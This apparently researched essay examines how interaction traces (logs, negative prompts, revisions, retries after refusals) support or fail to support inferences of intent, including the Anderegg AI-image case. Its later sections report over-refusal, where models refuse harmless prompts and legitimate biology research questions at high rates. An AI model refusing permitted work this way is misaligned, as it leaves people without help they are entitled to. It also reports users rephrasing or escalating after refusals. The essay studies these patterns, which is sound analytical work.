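# Inferring intent from how people prompt, refine and constrain generative AI

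## What records do people leave when they direct a generative model?

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or other media in response to an instruction, called a prompt. People seldom stop at one prompt. They correct the result, rule things out, try again, and keep or discard the output, and the software records much of this. Interaction traces are any records of how a person directed a model. Companies that run such models search these traces for signs of abuse, and prosecutors have offered them as proof of what a defendant meant to do. Both are trying to infer intent, the aim of bringing about a result.

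Suppose a student making a poster for a disaster film asks an image model for a city on fire at night. The first picture has a crowd where the title should go, so she tells the model to leave people out (a negative prompt). Over the next ten minutes she adjusts her request after each picture (iterative refinement), making the flames taller, moving the viewpoint to a hill and adding a river. Then she asks for a well-known real tower in flames, and the model refuses. She tries again with an invented tower, gets her picture and saves it. The next morning, while tidying up, she deletes the conversation.

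That makes seven traces, most of them timestamped: a first prompt, an exclusion, a run of revisions, a refusal, a retry, a saved image and a deletion. A reader who didn't know about the poster would see that somebody asked for a burning city, excluded people, asked for more fire, tried a real building, got a picture after a refusal, saved it and deleted the conversation.

Investigators have treated AI-generated images as evidence. When a man was charged in late 2025 with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, Justice Department officials pointed to images of a burning city that he had generated with ChatGPT, according to Malkin's *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (2026).

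### What a company's server stores

If the student uses a commercial service, the company holds a record of nearly all of her session. According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects prompts and uploaded files, the date and time of each request, the IP address (the number that identifies the internet connection), device identifiers, the features a person uses, the actions they take and any feedback they give on a response. Separate contracts govern what business customers send through the API, the interface other software uses to call the model.

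When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from her account at once, but some records can remain. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives 30 days as the usual limit for erasing the conversation from the company's systems, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats the company has already separated from the account. A picture she saved to her file library stays there until she deletes it separately. For example, a picture of a burning city could remain after she deletes the conversation explaining that it was for a film poster. OpenAI also keeps an audit record of formal requests to erase personal data.

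Other companies keep records for different periods. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets automatic deletion at 18 months unless the user changes it, and at 72 hours for temporary chats. Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes her activity. Anthropic normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. But if its automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows it to keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, so a score can remain for years after the text needed to check it has been deleted.

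### What stays on the user's own device

People can also download a model and run it themselves without sending their prompts to a company. The record is then on their own disk, and sometimes in the image file itself. Stable Diffusion WebUI and ComfyUI, two popular programs for making images locally, can save the prompt, the model's name and other settings in the file. *An Edge-First Multimodal Asset Management Studio and Retrieval Engine* (Lin, 2026) describes software that reads this information back, including negative prompts. It recovered all 53 labelled fields in a test set of ten files, three of them deliberately malformed. The test is far too small to give a general accuracy rate, but it shows that the information can be recovered.

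One of those fields is the seed, which sets the random noise the picture starts from. A user who specifies the same seed gets the same starting image, and the output "will be identical or practically so", according to the UK Judiciary's *Glossary of Terms*. An examiner who has the prompt, the model, the settings and the seed may therefore be able to recreate the picture and confirm that the record belongs to it. The examiner still won't know who typed the prompt, because an image file can carry its prompt with it when one person sends it to another.

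Text models leave a patchier record. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, ran ten scripted prompts through each of three local programs on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and searched the disks:

| Program | What the search recovered |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | Every prompt and every response, with times and settings |
| Ollama | Every prompt typed at its command line, but no responses; prompts sent from other software were missing from the history file |
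| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program; nothing from its interactive mode |

When someone uses llama.cpp's interactive mode, the only way to recover a prompt may be from a copy of the computer's working memory taken while the program is running. Finding no prompts on the disk is therefore weak evidence that nobody typed any.

Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program can indicate technical skill and perhaps an awareness of forensic methods. The inference about forensic awareness is doubtful. Murtuza also describes privacy and offline use as ordinary reasons for choosing local software, and these apply to a lawyer with confidential files as much as to a forger.

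### Who wrote the words in the log

A prompt in a log looks like a statement by the account holder. Quite often somebody or something else wrote part of it.

Some services rewrite prompts before the image model receives them. In an example that OpenAI publishes for developers, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised version puts the scarf on the otter, though the user didn't specify which animal wore it, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style should be heartwarming. A rewriter might similarly add fleeing crowds or exploding windows to the prompt for the student's poster, and a reader who saw only the revised prompt would think she had asked for them.

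OpenAI returns the revised prompt in a separate field, so an investigator can ask for both versions. Google turns its rewriter on by default for several Imagen models but, according to its *Use prompt rewriter*, returns the new text only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service can't switch off rewriting for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model. The same prompt can also produce different rewrites, so running it again later won't necessarily recover the words that the model received the first time.

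Local programs alter prompts too. LM Studio wraps the user's text in a template before passing it to the model, and the chat history may hold only the text as typed. A preset, a stored set of instructions and settings, can add more. Murtuza regards presets as possible signs of intent because they show how a user tailored the model. But LM Studio keeps synced and community presets in one folder and user-defined ones in another. The inference is much stronger for the second folder, because someone who downloads a preset may not have read every line of it.

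Copying is also routine among people who make images. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) describes prolific users who write templates with slots for others to fill in. In the dataset behind *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the share of submitted prompts that closely resembled others rose from roughly 70% in late 2023 to more than 83% by April 2024, as popular templates spread. These figures may include users who reused their own prompts, so the share of borrowed wording is probably lower.

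The clearest count of reused prompts comes from WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for conversations that shared their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. They found 774 such templates, which made up 39% of the dataset. Much of this was automated traffic, and WildChat's users are unusual in other ways, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot use. One template, which occurs 145,547 times, is a request for ChatGPT to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. When a person pastes the answer into Midjourney, their account records a detailed image prompt that ChatGPT wrote.

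The records also may not show who typed a prompt. A family may share an account, and an office or a café may share an IP address. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied how WildChat users revise requests for stories and kept finding near-identical prompts under different (scrambled) IP addresses. One person might have used several networks, or several people might have shared a prompt on a forum. The researchers could not tell for sure, and merged the addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded 677,000 conversations, partly because they worried that many people might be using one address. Companies can also use logins, which are better evidence but still do not identify the person typing. Some input is not deliberate. Gemini can activate when it hears a noise that resembles "Hey Google", and if it responds, Google treats what it heard as a normal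 request.

Even an accurate log may split one session across several conversations. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched each revised story prompt to the earlier prompt it most resembled, 94.2% of the matches were in a different conversation. People had opened a new chat and pasted in an altered version. The figure excludes changes that users asked for within a chat, but someone who reads a single conversation may still see the fifth attempt without the first four.

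### Intent and the states of mind that resemble it

Suppose the log is complete and the user typed this question in their own words: "How fast would a fire spread through my landlord's building?"

A tenant who intends to burn the building down might ask that. So might a tenant who has seen scorch marks around the sockets and fears a fire. She has knowledge, an awareness that something is so or is likely to follow. A third tenant would collect insurance if the building burned, which gives him a motive, a reason to want the fire, whether or not he would ever light one. Someone who has just watched the news about a tower fire may only be curious. A novelist working out a scene and a man lying awake enjoying the thought of the landlord's reaction are both engaged in fantasy, which needs no actual fire. A person whose rent went up this morning may simply be angry, and the anger may pass by evening.

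Anger, motive, knowledge and intent can overlap. An arsonist may well be angry, have a motive and know exactly what fire does, so evidence of anger neither establishes intent nor rules it out. Criminal law distinguishes these states in its own way, and for some offences knowledge is enough.

Much ordinary use involves harmless versions of these states. Malkin cites OpenAI's figures from September 2025, in which about half of ChatGPT messages were "asking" and more than a tenth were "expressing" personal reflections. In WildChat, Deshmukh and colleagues labelled 10.8% of English prompts of at least 20 words as requests for stories. Their hand check suggests that about a fifth of those labels were wrong, which would leave roughly one in twelve of these prompts asking for fiction.

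### How much a single trace can show

Statisticians have a standard way of expressing the weight of a piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio. Applied to interaction traces, it is the number of times more often a trace occurs among people with a harmful aim than among people without one:

likelihood ratio = P(trace, given a harmful aim) ÷ P(trace, given no harmful aim)

A ratio of 10 means that harmful users leave the trace ten times as often. At exactly 1 the trace is worthless as evidence, and below 1 it counts in the user's favour. The ratio combines with what one believed beforehand by a simple rule:

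posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare how likely two possibilities are. If a group has one user with a harmful aim for every 1,000 without, the prior odds that a randomly chosen user has one are 1 to 1,000.

In the Midjourney data behind *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), 22,563 of 30,394 users (74%) had entered more than one prompt. Nearly all users were presumably harmless, so 74% can serve as the return rate for harmless users. Nobody has measured the rate for harmful users. If it were 80%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.80 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.08, and the student's return with another prompt would move the odds of harmful intent from 1:1,000 to 1.08:1,000.

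A better estimate of the numerator would hardly help. If every harmful user came back, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, and the probability of a harmful aim would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%. A trace that most harmless people leave cannot have a large ratio, even if every harmful person leaves it too. Rarer traces can have larger ratios. Only 4,008 of the Midjourney users, 13%, had entered more than ten prompts, so the ratio for that trace could be at most about 7.6. The true ratio depends on how often harmful users enter more than ten prompts, which can't be counted without first knowing who the harmful users are.

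The ratios of several traces can be multiplied only if the traces are independent within both the harmful and the harmless group. Five traces with a ratio of 1.3 each would then give a combined ratio of 3.7. But traces from one session are rarely independent. Someone who revises a picture six times is more likely to run into a refusal, to retry and to save the result, whatever they want it for.

The ratio also depends on the comparison group. The question about the landlord's building may well have a high ratio when would-be arsonists are compared with all users, since few people ever ask it. But angry tenants might ask it about as often as would-be arsonists do, so the ratio would be closer to 1 if they were the comparison group.

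## What does a negative prompt show about its author's aim?

Ruling something out takes a decision, so a negative prompt might be stronger evidence of intent than the prompt it accompanies. If a student making a poster prompts for "a city on fire at night", she leaves open whether she wants people in it until she excludes them. In *United States v. Anderegg*, US federal prosecutors drew a much graver inference from an exclusion, alleging that a man making sexual images told the model to leave out adults.

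The worth of such an inference depends partly on what an exclusion does inside the model and partly on what ordinary users exclude.

### How an exclusion changes a picture

Stable Diffusion, the model in the Anderegg case, starts from random noise and removes it in stages, typically a few dozen. Each stage has four steps:

1. The model takes the noisy picture and the prompt, and predicts what the clean picture looks like.
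2. It makes another prediction from the same noisy picture, this time with the negative prompt.
3. The program starts from the negative prediction and moves towards the positive one, usually well past it.
4. It removes some of the noise to bring the picture closer to that result.

Step 3 follows a short formula:

prediction = negative + s × (positive − negative)

Here "positive" and "negative" are the two predictions, and s is the guidance scale, which controls how far the program moves. Values around 7 are common. Many models predict the noise instead of the clean picture, but the formula is the same.

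For example, at one spot in the student's poster, the model might predict flames from her prompt, with a brightness of 0.60 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). From the negative prompt, "people", it might predict somebody's coat in the firelight, at 0.55. With s at 7, the result is 0.55 + 7 × 0.05, or 0.90. The spot comes out brighter than either prediction because the program exaggerates the difference between them. With s at 1, the result is 0.60, the same as from the prompt alone, so the exclusion has no effect. It also has no effect, at any value of s, on a patch of sky where both predictions are 0.10.

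The program steers away from people at each stage of making the picture, rather than deleting them from the finished one, and the steering can fail. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, a 2024 paper on when exclusions take effect, reports that an exclusion starts to work only after the main prompt has given the picture some content to cancel. Applied too early, it can distort the structure of the image or even add the thing it was meant to keep out. So the student may have asked for an empty street even if her poster contains a crowd.

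Sometimes the exclusion has no effect. Some fast models produce a picture in a single step, and ordinary guidance fills their pictures with visual errors. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) proposed a way to add negative prompts, which no existing one-step method supported effectively at the time. An examiner who wants to know whether an exclusion shaped a picture therefore needs the model's name and the value of s as well as the text. But the user's expectation matters more for inferring aim, because someone who types an exclusion into a field that doesn't work has still tried to exclude something.

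Several tools keep exclusions apart from the main prompt. Stable Diffusion WebUI and ComfyUI, local programs that can save prompts inside image files, have a separate input for them. Midjourney has a "--no" command, which *Negative Prompts and the Affective Economies of Failure* (Padma and Haneef, 2025) treats as the tool's version of the negative prompt. In a chatbot that makes pictures, people can write "no people" in the request, and the exclusion then goes through any rewriting with the rest of the text. A separate field makes it clearer what the instruction was, but text can stay there from one picture to the next, long after the user has stopped thinking about it.

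### What people usually exclude

Most exclusions are complaints about quality. For *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) gathered the records of 6.5 million images posted between October 2023 and April 2024 on CivitAI, a site for sharing image models and the pictures made with them. They split the negative prompts at the commas and counted the phrases. "Bad anatomy" was the most common, followed by "watermark", "worst quality", "blurry" and "low quality". "Bad hands" and "extra limbs" were also in the top fifteen. None of the fifteen referred to a kind of person, a place or an age.

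Negative prompts also repeat the same phrases more than ordinary prompts do. The fifteen most common phrases in negative prompts have a combined frequency of 20.2%, compared with 7.6% for the fifteen most common in ordinary prompts. These phrases can't distinguish harmful users from harmless ones, because a forger and a wedding photographer both want to avoid blur.

The exclusions further down the list are more specific. CivitAI's users ruled out spiders, acne, closed eyelids, harsh light and evening gowns. About 11,000 different phrases occurred at least 500 times each, so an exclusion can seem odd to an investigator and still be fairly common.

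Negative prompts also regularly include terms related to nudity, and the same words can serve opposite purposes. One person may name a body part to keep a picture clothed, while another who wants a nude names it to exclude a badly drawn version. CivitAI rated 73% of the images from April 2024 above PG-13, so both kinds of user were probably common. The dataset also omits pictures that their makers chose not to post. Its frequencies describe one community's habits and may not apply to people who use a commercial design tool at work.

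People who have to think of their own exclusions seem to write different ones. In *Prompting AI Art* (2023), researchers explained to participants how negative terms worked, and 19 of the 50 used them. Of the 39 terms they wrote, 19 were meant to remove or change the subject, such as rocks on a beach, a "weird face", or the colour green in a picture of a red star. Only one participant tried to get rid of a watermark, but entered "remove watermark" as a negative term, which literally means that the watermark should stay. Another put a monarch butterfly in both the prompt and the negative terms.

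### Lists, habits and precautions

Users copy many exclusions from lists that other people wrote. In the release notes for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Padma and Haneef quote, the developer Stability AI suggested excluding "disfigured, ugly" and "too many fingers", and said only that this "occasionally fixes" the fingers. A user who follows that advice has made a choice, but a much smaller one than a user who thought of the words.

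Padma and Haneef interviewed six AI artists in India and studied ten Reddit posts and ten company documents. Most users they heard from considered negative prompts a gamble but valued the sense of control. One artist, Akhil, described "a very huge list of negative prompts which I add for all", and said that it sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. Padma and Haneef compare such lists to a ritual placebo. Six interviews can't show how common the habit is, but they do show that a long, detailed list may have nothing to do with the picture it accompanies.

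Some exclusions are precautions. The artists complained that nudity appeared in pictures when they hadn't asked for it, and Padma and Haneef describe users who add "nudity" as a negative prompt even when requesting something as harmless as a shower of flowers. These users want to avoid paying for a ruined picture and getting into trouble with the platform's moderators. Someone making lawful pictures of adults might exclude "child" for a similar reason, to keep anyone from looking underage. Software that searched the whole record for alarming words, without checking which field they were in, would flag both kinds of user even though they were trying to follow the rules. The likelihood ratio for exclusions like these may well be below 1.

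The published log studies don't seem to report how often people copy negative prompts. The nearest figure comes from the later analysis of the CivitAI data, *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*. The cleaned dataset had 5.86 million prompts, of which 2.75 million were distinct, so about 53% repeated another prompt word for word. That figure isn't specific to negative prompts, and it includes people who reran their own prompts. Copying may be even more common in negative prompts because their vocabulary is so narrow.

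Software can also write the exclusions. *Optimizing Negative Prompts for Enhanced Aesthetics and Fidelity in Text-To-Image Generation* (2024) describes NegOpt, a method for improving negative prompts automatically. The researchers developed it using some of the 256,224 public samples they collected from the image service Playground AI. When a user relies on such a tool, the exclusions reflect what tends to make pictures look good, and may show nothing more about what that user wants.

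### What prosecutors allege in United States v. Anderegg

In May 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin, on four counts: producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and transferring obscene material to a child under 16. Calvert (2024), in *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse Material*, cites a Washington Post report that this was potentially the first federal charge of its kind over images made entirely by AI. No court has found the charges proved.

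The claim about exclusions comes from the Justice Department's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), in which prosecutors asked a judge to keep Anderegg in custody before trial. By their account, the case began with an Instagram user who sent AI-generated images of naked minors to a fifteen-year-old boy in October 2023, after the boy had given his age. The user then explained how he made pictures with Stable Diffusion, asked whether the boy wanted custom ones, and sent several. In other messages, the same user discussed a sexual interest in children.

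Investigators linked the account to Anderegg's home, which they searched in February 2024. Prosecutors say his laptop held Stable Diffusion, add-ons that other users had built specifically to produce genitalia, and more than 13,000 AI-generated images. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of these allegedly showed nude or partly clothed prepubescent children. Prosecutors also say he used "extremely specific and explicit prompts" and used negative prompts "to avoid creating images that depict adults".

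That is the brief's only sentence about what he excluded. To argue that the evidence was strong, prosecutors relied on the link between the account and his home, the images on his devices and his familiarity with Stable Diffusion. They left out the negative prompts. Much of that argument concerned who had used the account. To show what he wanted from the boy, they pointed to the messages and the pictures he allegedly sent. The negative prompts support the case, but it could proceed without them.

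The prosecutors didn't quote the exclusions or say who wrote them or how many images they applied to. They also allege that some of the images include parts of adult bodies. If so, the exclusions either weren't applied to every image or sometimes failed, as negative prompts can. If the image files still contain their settings, an examiner could compare the files to find out which.

### What the appeals court decided

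Anderegg asked the trial judge to dismiss the possession count, arguing that the Constitution protects what a person keeps at home. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, a case summary for law students, he made a similar argument against the production count. In 2025, The Independent reported, the judge dismissed the possession count and let the other three proceed. The government appealed.

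Three Supreme Court decisions were the legal background to the appeal. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents a state from punishing someone merely for having obscene material at home. Obscene material is, roughly, sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to punish home possession of sexual images of real children, because shrinking the market protects those children. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban that covered virtual sexual images of minors, made without any real child, even if they were not obscene. Congress responded by banning obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under that law.

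On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, affirmed the dismissal of the possession count in *United States v. Anderegg*. The government had conceded that the images in the charges don't depict an actual child. Writing for the court, Lee (2026) concluded that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the outcome. The ruling covers obscene virtual images that a person possesses at home and left the production, distribution and transfer counts in place.

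The full opinion, reprinted in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), explains why. The government argued that *Stanley* applied only to material involving adults, but Lee read the decision as resting on the privacy of the home, whatever the material showed. The government also warned that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that such images might make abuse seem normal or sustain the market for real abuse images, and that investigators could no longer tell virtual images from real ones. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. The judges had misgivings about applying that decision to modern image generators, but a lower court can't overrule it. In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also urges the Court to clarify the law.

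This reasoning doesn't depend on what Anderegg meant to make. Even if he intended every detail of every image, *Stanley* would protect his possession of them at home. Lee mentions the negative prompts once, in the factual background, as part of what the government alleges. Judges who review a dismissal at this stage take the indictment's allegations as true and ask whether the charge could stand, without weighing the evidence. The ruling therefore doesn't show how strongly the negative prompts indicate intent.

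Some retellings present the allegation as fact. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, a child-protection group's account of the ruling, states that the man "filtered out depictions of adults". This wording drops "alleged" and also suggests that a negative prompt removes every adult from the output.

### When an exclusion is good evidence

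An exclusion is evidence of a person's aim when it is specific, the person wrote it themselves, and it rules out the lawful reading of the main prompt.

Someone who asks for a picture of a driving licence might exclude the word "specimen". A forger couldn't use a card with that word across it, whereas a teacher preparing a slide about identity fraud wouldn't mind it and might prefer it. If, hypothetically, 60% of forgers and 5% of harmless users excluded the word, the likelihood ratio would be 12. The exclusion still wouldn't prove forgery, because a film's props department would also want the word gone.

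If a popular template for pictures of licences excludes "specimen", the share of harmless users who exclude it might rise to 30%. The ratio would then fall from 12 to 2, although the words in the log would be the same. It therefore matters a great deal whether a user wrote an exclusion or copied it, and a count of copied negative prompts would be useful.

A negative prompt that excludes adults is specific enough to be informative, but its meaning depends on the main prompt. It is unremarkable in a request for a picture of a school playground. It would remove nearly every lawful reading of a sexual prompt that gives no ages, and could then be the most important line in the record. Anderegg's alleged prompts were less ambiguous. The Justice Department's announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*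 (2024), describes them as sexually explicit and related to minors. If that is right, the main prompts had already removed most of the lawful readings, and the exclusion adds little. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios as if the evidence were independent would count much of the same information twice.

A negative prompt that excludes adults could still help to rebut a claim of accident. Image models can produce things that nobody requested, so a defendant might argue that the model made the figures look young by itself. But a user who ran into that problem would be expected to exclude children, and excluding adults instead pushes the image toward younger figures.

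A defence lawyer could argue that the exclusion came with a list that the defendant copied, or with settings that he loaded from someone else's image. The rest of the collection offers a way to test this. If the same exclusion also appears in the files of his landscapes and cars, it was probably left over from such a list or settings. If it appears only beside sexual prompts, and especially if he changed its wording over time, he probably chose it.

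The exact wording also matters. "Adult" can mean a grown person, but it is also a common label for pornography, so someone who excludes "adult" may be trying to keep a picture clean. The sentence in the prosecutors' brief gives the purpose they attribute to the exclusions but not the words themselves, so it doesn't rule out this reading on its own. Explicit prompts in the same files, if prosecutors prove them, would make this reading very hard to believe.

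A defendant could also say that he misunderstood the negative prompt field, as the participant who wrote "remove watermark" apparently did. That is plausible for a beginner's first few pictures, but much less so for a software engineer with experience of AI models and 13,000 images on his laptop. He would have had many chances to notice that the field did the opposite of what he wanted.

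## What do repeated refining and rephrasing after a refusal show?

The more often harmless people make a long run of attempts, the weaker such a run is as evidence of what a person wants. It can look like strong evidence, especially if the model refused some of the attempts, because ten revisions record ten decisions, compared with one for a negative prompt.

### How often people revise their requests

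People often refine their prompts even when the model hasn't refused. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier answers to refine their work. If nearly all of those users were harmless, refinement can be at most about 1.17 times as common among harmful users as among harmless ones (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.857). Anthropic regards refinement as a sign of fluency with AI and recommends it. The rate across all chatbot use is probably lower, because the sample includes only substantive conversations with several exchanges. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which paired transcripts with users' own reports of how the conversations went, found at least one follow-up prompt in 61.5% of conversations.

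In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in an early version of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Of the messages after the opening one, about 55% were new requests, 36% tried again with a correction or other feedback, and nearly 7% repeated the request without adding anything. The researchers counted substantially reworded requests as new, so the share of repeat attempts may be higher. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were attempts with feedback. A long conversation made up mostly of corrections is therefore to be expected from an ordinary user.

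Other researchers used different categories and also found a lot of revision. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), 30.5% of follow-ups in real conversations gave concrete feedback on an earlier answer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat. The figure was 454 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public site where people try out different models.

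*Human Learning by Model Feedback* sorted Midjourney image prompts into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one picture. The average thread had 1.58 prompts. Most users wrote another prompt, but usually for a different picture. Only 645 threads, or 0.6%, had ten or more prompts, and the longest had 77.

Ten attempts at one picture are rare enough that they could be informative, but such persistence often has an ordinary explanation. One user in the Midjourney data who wanted a tiger logo started with a walking tiger, added a white background, then changed the tiger to running, and by the fourth prompt had it jumping with its mouth open, in gold and black.

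People also rephrase many times because their earlier attempts failed. In *MonitrLLM*, conversations that users considered failures had 6.11 user turns on average, against 3.12 for successful ones. *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) examined about 30,000 sessions from a public log of Stable Diffusion prompts and found that revising improved the pictures only a little. The number of attempts can reflect skill at prompting rather than intent, since an unskilled user may need twelve to make a birthday card and a practised forger may need only two to make a forgery.

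### What a revision can reveal

The content of a revision can be much more informative than the number of revisions, especially if the log includes the output the user was reacting to. A participant interviewed for *Promptify* (2023), a study of how people explore image prompts, wanted a character with pink hair and got green. They might then add "green hair" to the negative prompt. Without the picture, an investigator would know only that the user didn't want green hair. With it, the investigator could see that the user was correcting the model's mistake.

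Text works the same way. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a letter to a neighbour about noise, gets a polite draft and asks for a firmer one. Once he has that, he asks the chatbot to add that he knows which school the neighbour's children attend. The request for a firmer letter fits almost any aim. The second request is much stronger evidence of his intent because he already had a letter that would serve a lawful complaint and asked for a threat instead. Twenty revisions of the letter's tone would have shown much less than these two revisions did.

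People sometimes revise a prompt without having rejected the result. Another *Promptify* participant made image sets with and without a new keyword to learn what it did. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) identifies a class of "exploratory" prompts, which has no counterpart in the usual three-way division of web searches. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people making 3D scenes with AI, several participants decided that small adjustments didn't work, so they rewrote the whole prompt and treated each attempt as a new experiment. A sudden change of wording in a log may look like a change of plan even when the person still wants the same scene.

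### How the model steers the next request

A user's second message partly responds to the model, so some of its content may have come from the model. In the letter example, the chatbot might have ended its firm draft by offering to mention consequences if the noise continued. If the man had replied "yes, do that", the next draft would be harsher, but the idea would have been the chatbot's. His agreement would still be evidence of his intent, though weaker than if he had asked for the consequences himself.

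This kind of agreement is often tacit. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 cases in WildChat where the assistant proposed how to proceed. Users explicitly accepted only 29 of the proposals (7.3%) and often carried on without agreeing or objecting. It would be risky to assume that the user chose everything in the later drafts.

Sometimes the model writes the user's message. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that suggested follow-up questions. If a log doesn't distinguish tapped suggestions from typed questions, both will appear to be the user's own words. The problem was small on that service, where users chose a suggestion as their next action only 4.3% of the time when suggestions were available.

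People's wording also changes as they refine their prompts. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* found that prompts got longer and more complex over the longer Midjourney threads, which suggests that people were adding details they had left out. But the prompts also used more stock phrases, such as "highly detailed", and became easier for a language model to predict. The researchers think people were partly adapting to the language Midjourney handles best. Participants in *From Prompts to Worlds* similarly picked up terms for lighting and spatial layout from AI-generated scripts. An investigator might mistake the growing precision of such prompts for growing resolve, when the user has mostly learned the software's vocabulary.

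### Why people try again after a refusal

A user who tries again after a refusal knows that the model treated the request as unacceptable. But models also refuse acceptable requests, so trying again is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it would be if they refused only unacceptable ones.

Models also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates for recent models on several sets of harmless prompts. On XSTest, an older set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, the models wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they did so for between 15.2% and 45.2%. Separate classifiers also block some requests before the model responds. On a third set, OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's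 Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

How often a user is refused can depend more on the model than on anything the user does. *RefusalBench* (2026) put identical biology prompts to a range of models. Three models, including Amazon's Nova Pro, refused 0.6% of them, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Some prompts were more sensitive than others, but three models refused over half of those the researchers had written as legitimate research requests, including GPT-5.5, which refused 57.9%. A biologist who asked GPT-5.5 ten such questions could expect about six refusals, each an occasion to try again, whereas with Nova Pro she might work for months without one.

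These benchmarks concentrate on prompts that are likely to cause trouble. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, found that refusals, including justified ones, made up between 1.9% and 5.7% of replies from three OpenAI models in ordinary WildChat traffic.

Chance also plays a part, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a way of testing models called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It looks for prompts that a particular model passes about half the time, and over-refusal is one of its four categories. The researchers describe the chance of passing with a standard formula from educational testing:

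P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the difficulty of the prompt. For over-refusal, a pass means that the model answers a harmless request. The chance of a pass is 50% when θ equals β, 73% when θ is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. So when θ equals β, a harmless question is as likely to be refused as answered, whatever the person asking it intends.

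Kireyev found this in real logs. One user twice asked GPT-4 Turbo whether a more powerful AI would agree to create a game about the Second World War. The prompts were identical except for one space or similar character, but the model refused one and answered the other. The refusal rate also changed over time, rising from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024 in Kireyev's sample of riskier prompts to that model. When a reworded request gets an answer after a refusal, the rewording may have made no difference, even if it looks to an investigator as though the user found wording that worked.

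People with harmless aims may also try again after a refusal, for example because their first request was unclear. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students using ChatGPT, has a category for messages that correct a misunderstanding, many of which begin "no I meant". These students were mostly clarifying coursework requests after an unhelpful answer, but a misread request can also lead to a refusal.

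Some people who keep rephrasing after a refusal are irritated. Others want to see what the system will do, and Kireyev notes that the users of WildChat and LMSYS tend to be enthusiasts and testers. Repetition can also be part of research. Wang and colleagues ran each prompt 40 times to estimate how often a model passes it. A log of 40 identical requests, about half of them refused, would look obsessive to someone who didn't know the purpose.

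And some people try again because they want to hurt somebody and still need the answer. A retry is consistent with that aim too.

### What users do next

Most people who get a refusal don't argue with it. Kireyev's main sample contains 22,242 conversations that began with a refusal, all of them opening with a prompt that moderation software had scored as at least slightly risky. Users sent another message in only 3,046 of these conversations, or about 14%. Kireyev had a language model classify those messages and did the same for a sample of 2,000 conversations in which the model had complied. Leaving out empty messages, the results were:

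| What the user's next message did | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retried, rephrased or refined the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalated, for example with threats or manipulation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Moved to a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanked the model, made small talk or did something else | 4.3% | 1.9% |

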